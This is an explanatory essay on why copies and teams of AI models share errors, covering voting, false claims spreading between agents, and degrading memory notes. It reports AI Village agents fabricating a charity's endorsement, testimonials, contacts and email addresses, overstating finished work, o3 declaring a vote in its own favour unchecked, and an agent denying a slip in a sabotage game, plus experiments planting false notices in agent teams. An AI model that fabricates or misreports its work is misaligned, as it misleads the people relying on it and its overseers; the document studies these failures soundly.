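About half of the faults involved more than one program. People, like copies of a model, can make the same mistake in quite different code. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent but can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

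The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were at most about 1,000 lines long, and the researchers warn that the result might not extend to other applications. Most of the students had little professional experience, but the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others.

Voting was still worthwhile despite the shared faults. Littlewood and colleagues report that a majority vote was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, across all possible groups of three from the 27 programs. Some groups, though, were considerably less reliable than some of the individual programs. The experiment is evidence against calculating a group's reliability by multiplying failure rates, but not against using groups.

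### How different designs can do better

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed by different methods. A case can then be hard for one method and easy for another. If A and B are two methods, with failure probabilities θA and θB on each case, then:

P(both fail) = average of θA × average of θB + covariance of θA and θB

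The covariance replaces the variance in the earlier formula. It is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods and negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. For copies in the same context, θA and θB are identical, so the covariance equals the variance, which can't be negative.

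Suppose a different model joins the worked example. It also has 20 hard questions and the same error rates, so its overall accuracy equals the first model's. If both models find the same 20 questions hard, they both err 10% of the time, exactly like two copies. If they share ten of the hard questions, the figure drops to 5.8%. If they share none, it is 1.6%, half of what it would be if their errors were independent.

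In a small experiment by Zietsman (2026), four AI reviewers looked for bugs planted in short programs, with five attempts at each. One bug swapped the fuel reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed it every time and insisted that the swapped figures were correct, whereas Gemini caught it every time. More copies of Claude would probably not have helped, but adding Gemini would. Another bug broke a rule about medical diagnosis codes, and all four reviewers missed it on every attempt. Zietsman chose obscure rules to find such gaps, so the experiment doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary code.

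In practice, many of the cases that are hard for one model are usually hard for others too. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models often choose the same wrong answer. A different model can also be so much weaker that a second copy of the better one would be preferable. Littlewood and colleagues add that using different methods has the clearest advantage when a system fails only if all its parts fail. With a majority vote among three, mixing equally reliable methods can make the result worse in some constructed cases.

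### A vote on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, an October 2026 benchmark, tested fifteen different models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Their wrong answers matched 87% of the time. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

Voting helped in some respects, although the researchers conclude that it does not. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was almost ten percentage points above their average accuracy of 74.6%. Someone who didn't know which model was best would have done better to trust the vote than a model picked at random. The vote fell short of Gemini partly because the models' errors were correlated and partly because an equal vote lets many weak models overrule a few strong ones. Shared errors still made the vote much less accurate. If fifteen models with the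 same average accuracy had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Each question had only four options, so fifteen random guessers would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the group collectively knew the answers.

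Voting could not have settled some of the hardest questions, because a few referred to a document that the models had not received and others depended on court rulings issued after their training. This missing information would affect fifteen copies of one model as much as fifteen different models. Using copies of Gemini would have avoided the problem of weaker voters, but the copies would probably have repeated most of Gemini's mistakes.

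### A million steps without an error

Under some conditions, votes among samples of one model work extremely well. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used them to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks is moved between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong would make about a thousand mistakes, and a single mistake spoils the solution.

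The researchers gave each move to a new agent running GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model. The agent's context contained only a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. Several agents answered separately for each move, and voting continued until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

If p is the error rate of one answer and all the errors go to a single wrong alternative, the chance that the right answer gets k votes ahead before the wrong one does is:

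P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

If p is one in a thousand and k is 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the chance of any mistake in the whole solution is about 0.1%. The required lead grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a much longer task needs few extra votes. In the actual run, the agents completed the puzzle without an error.

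The method depends on the right answer being the most likely one at every step. Its probability can be below one half if each wrong answer is less likely still. If the right answer has a 30% chance and a single wrong answer has the other 70%, the right answer wins a vote that requires a lead of three only 7% of the time, and requiring a larger lead reduces that chance further. One such step among the million would usually ruin the solution. Meyerson and colleagues divided the task so finely that it contained no such steps, which would be the equivalent of Eckhardt and Lee's 20 hard questions.

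They also discarded suspect replies, which were those that ran past 750 tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces) or had the wrong format, even if software could have repaired it. Short replies had an error rate of around one in a thousand, compared with about 10% for replies over roughly 700 tokens. Long replies were rare, so discarding them barely changed the overall error rate, but discarding suspect replies had a larger effect on correlated errors. If the errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on no more than one or two moves in the entire puzzle. This happened much more often without the strict rules, and discarding suspect replies reduced the number.

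The copies' errors were still somewhat correlated. In an early check, the model answered the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice and repeated no errors. But in the full puzzle, a few moves were unusually hard for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes in such cases, so that the copies don't all start from the same text.

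Most long projects are much less suitable for this method. The researchers supplied the strategy, the moves were all very similar, and they could measure the model's error rate in advance because they knew every correct answer. They tested carrying out a known plan, which they distinguish from working out the plan, where the right answer may not be the most likely one. The most likely answer can be wrong even when a step is small. For example, if a model usually adds 30 days when asked to add a month to a date, a vote among its copies will usually choose that too.

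## How one agent's false claim becomes the group's belief

Copies of a model that work separately mostly share the mistakes typical of that model. Once agents read one another's messages, they can also share a one-off mistake. A transmitted error is a mistake that one agent makes and others adopt from its messages or files. It can reach an agent that runs a different model and would never have made the mistake alone.

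This usually starts with a claim that nobody has checked, like the message about prices in pence in the theatre example. A chat message about a file reads the same whether the sender has just opened the file or invented it, and the agents that read the message have their own tasks, so they may not check. If one agent mentions a guest list, another drafts invitations and a third looks for a venue of the right size. An agent that reads the chat later sees that three agents have written as if the list exists.

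*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output implies the claim, or if its conclusion or action would no longer hold without the claim in its context. By this definition, the agent that drafts the invitations has adopted the claim that the guest list exists, even though it never stated it.

When agents repeat a claim without checking it, their replies look like confirmation but add no evidence. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and an agent that checks a claim reports it as true 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. One report multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Four agents that checked separately, with independent errors, raise the odds to 256 to 1. If only one checked and the other three repeated its message, the odds stay at 4 to 1, because the three would have written the same thing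 whether or not the claim was true. If the first agent made the claim up, the odds stay even. In each case the reader sees four agents agreeing, and can't tell the cases apart unless the agents say how they know.

### The 93-person contact list

In spring 2025 the agents in the AI Village had to organise an event for human guests, and OpenAI's o3 hallucinated a list of 93 contacts for it. Every agent came to believe in the list, and Tekofsky reports that each lost more than eight hours to it, or about four of the Village's two-hour working days. The event still took place, and 23 people came.

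Tekofsky attributes the spread to "sycophantic agreement", meaning the agents went along with what another agent told them. It probably also helped that o3 had taken the lead on the event, which gave the others some reason to expect it to know about the contacts. Still, any of them could have asked o3 for the file and tried to open it.

On the same project, one agent did check a claim of o3's, as Tekofsky recounts in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*. Viewers had encouraged a public vote on whether o3 should stay in charge, and o3 announced a result in its own favour without looking at the votes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked them and found that nine of the 13 were against o3. This claim may have failed, while the belief in the contact list survived, because the votes could be counted. An agent that searches for a list and finds nothing can still suppose that the list is in a folder it can't see.

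o3 went on spreading false information for months, until the organisers removed it from the Village. Gemini 2.5 Pro's habit of mistaking its misclicks for system bugs had a similar effect on a smaller scale, because other agents began to doubt their own computers. None of these agents were copies.

### The charity's rejection

Later in 2025 the agents had the goal of reducing global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that helps people find out which benefits they are eligible for. Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 then emailed charities to promote the tool. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered. Two of its representatives wrote separately to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and both turned the tool down.

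Opus 4.1 read its rejection correctly. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that the charity, Heifer, had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this was "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people approve of a product. The other agents used the false inference even though the same message reported the refusal.

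The claim grew over dozens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and told another charity that Heifer had tested its loading speed, though o3 had run that test. At one point the supposed tester was Heifer's senior director. Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool and that one or two other charities were about to start using it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added that Heifer had praised the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes. Opus 4.1 first combined its own rejection with Sonnet 4.5's claim, and eventually wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it around the world.

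Opus 4.1 is the most instructive of the four because its memory notes, and so every prompt it received, contained both the fact of its own rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof. Tekofsky found no intention to lie in its recorded reasoning and compares the behaviour to doublethink. Opus 4.1 may also have repeated the claim simply because an email promoting a tool needs reasons to use it, and the rejection supplied none.

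### What the agents passed on and what they invented alike

The agents passed on the claim that Heifer had validated the tool. Sonnet 4.5 announced it, Opus 4.1 recorded it as Sonnet 4.5's claim, and it then appeared in the emails. OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from another developer, also used the supposed endorsement in its own emails.

The embellishments are harder to trace to any message. Tekofsky judges that Claude 3.7 Sonnet arrived independently at roughly the same fabrications as Haiku 4.5, and a second batch of emails supports this. In these emails, the agents were promoting a daily puzzle game they had built for another goal to journalists and podcast hosts. There was no misread rejection to start from this time, but Haiku 4.5 still wrote that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game, Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using it as a warm-up in class, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet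 invented testimonials and user numbers. Sonnet 4.5 made things up from its first emails, while the others started after about five to ten.

The message about Heifer therefore seems to have determined what the Claude agents exaggerated more than whether they exaggerated. The comparison is imperfect because the agents still shared a chat and could see one another's work. They are also different Claude models rather than copies of one model, so their shared tendency to exaggerate could come from Anthropic's training methods or from writing promotional emails.

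Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven emails in the same project, all truthful. GPT-5 also wrote seven, some with invented endorsements. Gemini may be more honest, but most of the Claude agents started inventing things at around their seventh email, so Gemini may also have stopped before it would have done the same. The Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, but only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had also made up most of the addresses.

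### One agent among peers who are wrong

Unlike the Village record, experiments can measure how an agent answers before and after it reads the others' messages. *When Agents “Misremember” Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions with known answers. It studies the Mandela effect, in which many people share a false memory, such as that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.

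Each model first answered the questions alone. It then read a discussion in which other agents argued for one wrong option, which the researchers had picked, with a language model's help, as the most tempting. In one version, the peers had no assigned roles and backed one another up. In the other, five peers followed a plan in which one proposed the wrong answer, another invented supporting details, a third agreed, a fourth posed as an expert, and the last raised doubts and then gave in. The table shows how often some of the models answered wrongly.

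| Model | Alone | After peers without roles | After peers with roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 36.0% | 41.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5% | 28.7% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 50.4% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 26.0% | 56.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.5% | 68.9% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6% | 70.3% | 99.7% |

Knowing the answer gave models only limited protection against peers' false claims. On general-knowledge questions, the models erred only 9% of the time when alone, but peers without assigned roles led them to abandon 48% of their correct answers. Larger models were not reliably more resistant, since the largest Qwen model yielded to peers about as often as the smallest.

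Xu and colleagues varied the number of peers for two models. When the peers had no roles, their influence grew until there were about seven and then levelled off. When the peers had roles, their influence peaked at six. With nine or more, the models made fewer errors than they had made alone. Xu and colleagues think such a large, well-coordinated group looks suspicious to the models. If so, the peers helped, because they always argued for the most tempting wrong option and a model that distrusted them could rule it out.

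The peers in this experiment agreed because their instructions made them, not because they shared a model. The experiment therefore measures how readily one agent defers to others, but doesn't test how copies of the same model influence one another.

### One false notice in a working team

Xie and colleagues studied whole teams of three or four agents in six frameworks, which are ready-made software for running several agents together. They edited the first agent's instructions to include a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, then counted how many agents incorporated the notice or relied on it.

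In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the error in every run, and in the sixth an average of 89% did. Some of the teams had a reviewer, but this made no difference. How fast the error spread depended on which agents read each other's messages. It moved one step at a time when agents worked in a line, and reached everyone within about three messages when they shared a chat.

In the two frameworks where all messages passed through a manager, an error that began with the manager reached 100% of the agents. An error that began with an ordinary worker reached only 10% in one framework and 16% in the other, because the manager usually didn't adopt it.

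To describe the spread, Xie and colleagues borrow from models of contagion. Let β be the chance that an agent adopts a claim after reading one message from an agent that has adopted it. If k such agents write to it in the same round, and each message works as a separate attempt, then:

P(adopts) = 1 − (1 − β)^k

For a shared chat with five agents, the researchers estimated β, the chance that one message persuades an agent, at 0.37. Four messages then succeed 84% of the time. In the formula, each repetition counts as new information, and the agents treated it that way too. A claim initially spreads if β × ρ is larger than δ, the rate at which agents drop the claim. The number ρ describes how densely the agents are connected, and in a shared chat it equals the number of other agents each one reads. Here β × ρ is 0.37 × 4, or about 1.5, and δ was only 0.025.

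The researchers fitted the model to the spread of a meaningless codeword, so it describes only how agents repeat a text, not how they come to rely on a claim. The threshold also fails for agents that work in a one-way line. There ρ is zero, so the codeword should die out, but an average of 92% of the agents in the line had repeated it by the end.

Whether a whole team adopts an error also depends on where the error came from. An agent's own instructions carry more authority than a colleague's message, so the first agent had good reason to obey them. When Xie and colleagues put a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it rarely reached the team's finished work. It did so less than 12% of the time in all but one of 18 combinations of framework and task, and often never. When they presented the same kind of claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it got through 77% to 100% of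 the time in five frameworks and 32% to 52% of the time in the sixth, CrewAI. Teams are therefore less likely to adopt a false claim than the first experiment suggests, as long as the claim arrives without any sign of authority. o3's contact list carried some authority because it came from the agent in charge.

An error also takes more work to remove the longer it stays. A correction at the second step had to deal with one round of contaminated messages, while a correction at the sixth step had to deal with almost four. These figures measure how much false text had built up, not whether the agents had become less willing to accept the correction.

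Xie and colleagues then tried to stop the spread with software that intercepts messages between agents, splits them into single claims, and compares each claim with a record of those already confirmed. The software passes on claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender, along with the evidence. It labels the rest as unverified and looks up some or all of them, depending on the setting. With the software, 89% to 94% of the tasks stayed free of the planted error, compared with 32% when each agent only reviewed its own message before sending it.

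Blocking false claims was essential. When the software found them but let them through, only 3% of the tasks stayed clean, about the same as with no protection. The strictest setting used more than four times as many tokens as self-review. The software also checked claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and most projects have no such reference for questions like whether a contact list exists.

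The tasks, which included data analysis and competition mathematics, had right answers. Xie and colleagues varied the framework but not the mix of models, so their results don't show whether copies of one model pass on a claim more readily than a team of different models would.

### Following the majority without hearing a reason

Agents also respond simply to how many others hold a view. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, isolated this effect in groups of copies of one model. Each agent was randomly assigned one of two arbitrary options. The researchers then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it every other agent's current choice and asked it to choose. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and were not told to agree. There was no right answer, so joining the majority was not a mistake.

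Let m be the majority's lead as a share of the whole group, so that a split of 60 to 40 gives m = 0.2. For nearly all the models, the chance that an agent chose the majority's option followed one formula:

P(joins the majority) = ½ × (1 + tanh(βm))

Here β, which is unrelated to the β for messages, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If β is 1 and the split is 60 to 40, an agent joins the larger side about 60% of the time, so the split stays roughly the same. If β is 3.5, it does so 80% of the time. The next agents then see a larger lead, and the majority grows until everyone agrees.

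In groups of 50, copies of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while copies of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, the tendency to follow the majority (β) weakened as the group grew, until agreement became very unlikely. This happened at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. These models date from 2023 and 2024. If more capable models still follow the majority more strongly, current models would do so in even larger groups.

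When the study appeared in a journal in August 2026, ScienceAlert gave an example of how this could go wrong. Agents on a software project might keep choosing an inefficient function simply because it is already common in the code.

De Marzo and others later used questions on which the models did have a preference. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), groups of copies of nine models chose between opposing opinions, with 100 pairs in all. The formula needed one more term, h, for the model's own leaning:

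P(chooses the first option) = ½ × (1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

Here m is the first option's lead, which is negative if the other option is ahead. The leaning h has the same effect as extra votes. In a group of 50, an h of 0.2 counts as much as a lead of ten votes. If the other option is ahead by more than that, an agent will probably vote against its own leaning, and if β is also large enough, the whole group can stay with that option.

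In groups of 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B, a large enough starting majority could keep the group from moving to the option the model preferred. On a question about how to classify sex and gender, groups that started evenly split always moved to the preferred option. When 35 of the 50 copies started on the other side, some groups stayed there, and when 45 did, nearly all stayed. On renewable energy against fossil fuels, the groups moved to the model's preference from every starting point. A starting majority could hold against the model's preference in more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma, about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT.

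A majority could also persist after its cause was removed. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50. They removed these agents once the group had switched, and the group did not switch back. They conclude that small numbers of manipulative agents can tip a group permanently, but 35 is not a small number relative to 50.

These were mostly matters of opinion, so "misaligned" here means contrary to what the group would have chosen from an even start. Whether groups of copies hold on to a false fact in the same way is unknown. If they do, withdrawing the original claim will not correct the group once most of its members have adopted it. Group size may matter too. City St George's, a university in London, reports on another study, in which agents had to coordinate and the outcome could change qualitatively with group size, so tests at one size are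 not enough.

### When passing work on removes errors

A chain of agents can also improve a text. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a question, and each later agent read the question and all earlier answers before writing an updated one. The researchers split the answers into individual claims and compared these with reference facts. They then gave each answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1, based on this comparison and a language model's judgement.

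In chains of three agents, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. From one agent to the next, agents corrected or weakened 54.6% of the claims, made 7.3% worse, and deleted or wrongly "corrected" 15.2%. Both measures could fall because an agent that cuts doubtful sentences lowers the hallucination score but also removes some true sentences.

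The improvement may not come from passing the text on. The agents ran three different models, and the published averages imply that the order was always GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, then Llama 3 70B, because Llama's average score matches the average for the last agent in a chain of three to six decimal places. Llama might have scored just as well if it had answered first.

In the test closest to a chain of copies, one model revised its own answer. The revised answer scored 0.371, compared with 0.418 without revision, and accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.781. This was a milder form of the same pattern.

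Whether a chain filters errors or adds to them depends on two rates. Suppose that at each hand-over the next agent corrects a share c of the false claims and turns a share a of the true claims into false ones. If a share e of the claims was false before, the share afterwards is:

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × a

Repeated hand-overs move the share of false claims towards a/(a + c), wherever it started. With c at 30% and a at 5%, that level is about 14%. After two hand-overs, the same agents would lower the share from 40% to 25% in a poor draft but raise it from 5% to 10% in a good one.

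In a chain of copies, c is probably low for errors that are typical of the model, because the next copy finds the same claim plausible, but it can be higher for a one-off slip. The rate also depends on the next agent's task. In *Hallucination Cascade*, each agent had to rework the text itself, on topics the models had learned about in training. In the Village, the agents were using the claim for another task, such as writing an invitation or an email.

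Their claims also couldn't be checked against what a model learns in training. A model may know from training where photosynthesis takes place, but not whether o3 has a contact list or what a charity wrote last Tuesday. Other agents can filter out such a claim only if somebody looks at the file or the email. If nobody does, c is close to zero, and each agent that passes the claim on may exaggerate it.

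### Why more scepticism is not a cure

Teaching agents to distrust one another helps to some extent. Xu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to settle on its own answer first and to demand good reasons for changing it. Peers with no assigned roles then overturned 18% of its correct answers, compared with 46% without the prompt.

The researchers took the same idea further by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of agents resisting false claims. The share of right answers that peers making such claims overturned dropped from 62% to 16%. But when all the peers argued for the right answer, the fine-tuned model gave a wrong answer to 38.5% of the questions it had answered correctly alone, compared with 1.5% before the training. It had learned to reject whatever its peers recommended, even when they agreed with its own correct answer.

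Anthropic tested the two failures separately, using tasks that had correct answers. The first test looked for too much trust. An agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, and its only information about the world came from four scouts. The scouts were scripts, not copies of the agent. One of them lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. Because the scouts' reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' routing decisions fell to 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

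In the other test, groups did badly if they gave too little weight to information that only one member had. Four agents, all running the same model, chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option. The decisive facts in favour of the better one were spread among individual members, so each had to share what it knew and consider what the others shared. Over 400 rounds per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, well below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

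The copies in these groups had different contexts, which together contained all the information they needed. As in similar studies of people, the groups settled on what everyone already knew. Copies either did not share facts that only they had, or stopped arguing for them once the group seemed to agree.

Anthropic concludes that making an agent more sceptical improves its performance on one of these tests and worsens it on the other. Suppose an agent accepts an unusual claim from a single peer with probability d, whether the claim is true or false. It then adopts a share d of the false claims and rejects a share 1 − d of the true ones, so lowering d makes it adopt fewer false claims but reject more true ones. Both error rates can fall only if the agent accepts true claims more readily than false ones.

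Some agents can do that. After Xu and colleagues trained Llama on examples of both good and bad advice, false arguments from peers without roles overturned 19% of its right answers, while correct advice overturned only 1%. Mythos 5 did best on both of Anthropic's tests. According to Anthropic, every model it tested understood in the abstract that consensus is not necessarily evidence, but the other models failed to apply this principle without a prompt.

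## False memories of progress in projects that run for weeks

An agent on a long project relies on its own earlier notes as well as messages from other agents. Several weeks of work won't fit in its context, so it writes down what seems important and later has little other record of the work. A wrong note carries a mistake from one session into the next. One such mistake is a false completion, in which the agent sincerely reports or remembers finishing a task it did not finish.

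Most of the Village's evidence applies to copies only by analogy, but its agents' memories are a partial exception. Each session of an agent normally runs the same weights as the session before, so an agent reading its own earlier notes is much like a copy reading another copy's notes. If a claim seemed plausible to the agent when it wrote the note, it will probably seem plausible when the agent reads it later.

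### How "possibly sent" becomes "sent"

Kozobarich writes that a Village agent has to decide after every 40 actions what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent condenses it, and the next session starts from the condensed version. One of the agents, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote, "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it."

Suppose that an agent working on the theatre's website wants to ask the theatre whether its seating plan is up to date.

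1. The agent writes an email and clicks "Send", but the page freezes. The action log shows the click and no confirmation.
2. After its fortieth action, the agent adds a line to its memory: "Asked theatre about seating plan. Possibly sent, page froze."
3. A few days later the agent condenses the file, and the line becomes "Sent theatre a question about seating plan."
4. The next session reads this line, finds no reply in the inbox, and tells the other agents that the theatre has no corrections to the plan.

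No session in this example makes an obvious mistake. Condensing a file means leaving words out, and the frozen page seems unimportant a few days later. The last step would be an acceptable guess if the theatre had received the email. But the other agents now have what looks like the theatre's approval of a plan that still shows the missing row.

Doubts are easily lost because once a qualification is missing from the notes, later summaries can't restore it. If the word "possibly" has an 80% chance of surviving each rewrite, it has a 33% chance of surviving five rewrites and an 11% chance of surviving ten. Even at 95% per rewrite, its chance of surviving ten is only 60%. The claim it qualifies, that the email went out, is more likely to survive because later work depends on it.

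Losing the doubt matters more when a project depends on many such claims. If ten emails were each 90% likely to have gone out, the chance that all ten did is only 35%. An agent that remembers them as "sent" rather than "possibly sent" has no reason to check.

Within a session, the agents often catch this kind of mistake because they can check their memory against the log of their actions, but after several summaries only the conclusion is left. Kozobarich adds that an agent that finds a gap in its memory may also invent a plausible explanation and then treat it as fact.

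Keeping more records has not solved the problem in the Village. The agents write handoff notes, onboarding guides and lists of lessons learned, but they seldom reread them and often have to learn the same lessons again. They can now also search the Village's history, but Kozobarich reports that it has not become part of their working memory. One likely reason is that an agent searches only when it has a question, and an agent that reads "sent" in its notes sees no reason to check.

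Some newer agents keep more of the original detail. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, describes an experimental feature added to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with GPT-6 Astra. The agent keeps notes from one context to the next and can search its earlier contexts. This would preserve the frozen page in the theatre example, although the agent would still have to look for it.

A written judgement hardened in a similar way in a demonstration with true copies. *Trick, Treat, or Trust?* (2026), from the AI lab of the technology company Cognizant, gave 16 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 different characters in a simulated haunted village. One copy played a reverend who had appointed himself judge of tricksters and kept a public log of visitors. It described a 3,000-year-old mummy as suspicious, and the entry soon became "confirmed deceiver". When the mummy dropped its grand manner and spoke plainly,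 the reverend took this as more manipulation. The role strongly encouraged such behaviour, so the demonstration can't show how often copies would do this in ordinary work.

### Notes that were wrong from the start

False memories don't always come from summaries. In 2025 several Village agents wrote down things that had never been true, and different models did so in different ways.

OpenAI's o3 often invented data when it couldn't find any. It once started with a fresh memory, got stuck opening a Twitter account, and made up a name and password as placeholders. Tekofsky suspected that o3 lost the detail that these were placeholders when it compressed its memory, so the organisers compared how often the agents invented placeholders and later took them for real data. They found that o3 did this a lot and that none of the others had the habit, though Tekofsky gives no counts.

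The placeholders were also unusually plausible. When asked to create a personal website, o3 invented a person called Alex Doe to put on it. A later session would probably recognise "name goes here" as a placeholder, but it could easily take "Alex Doe" for a real person. The Hindustan Times quotes another case, in which o3 promised to collect contacts from its "personal alumni Slack", a chat group that did not exist. The 93-person contact list may also have started as a placeholder.

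The Claude agents tended to exaggerate how much they had finished. When the agents had to design a benchmark and test themselves on it, Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 tests but had done only a fraction of them, according to Tekofsky. It often wrote a description of a document instead of the document, or built a web page with buttons that did nothing. Claude Opus 4.1 reported good progress at Mahjongg Solitaire without having matched any tiles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had sent outreach emails for its online shop and set up pages on Instagram and Google, until a fan wrote to say that none of this had happened.

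Such reports also came from models other than Claude and from outside the Village. Gemini 2.5 Pro overstated its results in the benchmark project too, though perhaps less. *Agents of Chaos*, a study from February 2026, describes several cases in which agents reported completing a task when the state of the computer system contradicted their reports.

It is hard to establish whether all these reports were sincere. The Village's organisers reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, or about one summary in 1,700, in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. This figure doesn't show what share of the false claims were deliberate, because most of the summaries presumably had nothing to do with false claims, and an agent could intend to deceive without writing it down.

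Kozobarich offers a simpler explanation for many false reports of success. The Village's goals are open-ended and often have no score, so an agent has to decide when a task is finished. It can then mistake a long document or a finished-looking web page for the result. Once one agent announces that it is wrapping up for the day, others follow.

Gemini 2.5 Pro made a different mistake, which led it to underrate its abilities. In the contest to sell merchandise, it spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place, and it recorded these misclicks in its memory as system bugs. It eventually published a plea for help, saying its computer was in "a state of advanced, cascading failure". Later it did very well at an online game but gave up because the page would not scroll, although there was nothing to scroll to.

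Reports of faulty buttons made other agents doubt their own computers. These reports could seem true because every agent misclicks sometimes, and an agent that has just read one can blame the button when its own click does nothing. In a later project, the agents reminded one another to check where a bug came from. It is also sensible to check where the claims in a memory file came from.

### When the group trusts the wrong record

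A false memory does more damage when other agents defend it. In one incident, Village agents hallucinated a document and spent a day searching for it. When humans told them that it did not exist, the agents took this as gaslighting. Kozobarich notes that the agents' logs recorded the search and a discussion about whether the document was real, but these records were evidence only that the agents had looked for it.

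The second instance of Opus 4.5, which joined in January 2026, later described the incident in a history of the Village as a formative moment in which the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". If the search took place in 2025, this agent was not there and must have relied on other agents' records.

Kozobarich does not date the incident, and it may be the same event as the search for o3's contact list in spring 2025, so a tally of such incidents could count it twice. A contact list is a kind of document, but Kozobarich mentions one day of searching, while each agent lost about four working days to the list. The next three episodes are separate events with different dates and causes.

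#### A true memory that looked false

On 27 November 2025, when the agents were writing blogs, a reader's comment led two Claude agents to misjudge their own records. The reader had asked on Claude Opus 4.5's blog whether that agent was too gullible for long tasks. Opus 4.5 replied and mentioned the exchange in the group chat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read this, thought the comment was on its own blog, and claimed to have mentioned it earlier. It searched all four of its posts, found no such comment, and announced that it had found the day's fourth false completion.

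The comment and the reply both existed on Opus 4.5's blog, so this was not a false completion. Opus 4.5 pointed out that the comment would have been on its own post. But it then opened a form for new replies, mistook the empty form for proof that it had never answered, and concluded that it had hallucinated the reply. It answered the reader again and then saw both replies on the page. It still published a post about gullibility that repeated the hallucination claim, and corrected itself in the chat only after another reader pointed out the mistake.

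So the group's mistake that day was to reject a true memory. Sonnet 4.5 was right that agents can sincerely remember things that never happened, and right to advise verifying sources, but it had looked in the wrong place. Opus 4.5 checked the source but misread it, probably in part because Sonnet 4.5 had just suggested what Opus 4.5 would find.

Claude Opus 4.1 also wrote a post replying to the comment, as if the reader had addressed it. The mix-up started because the Claude agents have trouble telling one another apart. Their names in the notes and the chat differ by little more than a version number. Several copies of one model working under similar names would presumably mistake one another's past for their own at least as easily.

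#### A message that its sender denied

In 2026 the agents built a role-playing game together and held a sabotage contest. Each day every agent secretly rolled a virtual die. An agent that rolled a one had to add a reference to an egg to the game's code without the others noticing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rolled a one and accidentally mentioned it in a routine progress update. Opus 4.5 noticed immediately, but Sonnet 4.5 denied having revealed anything.

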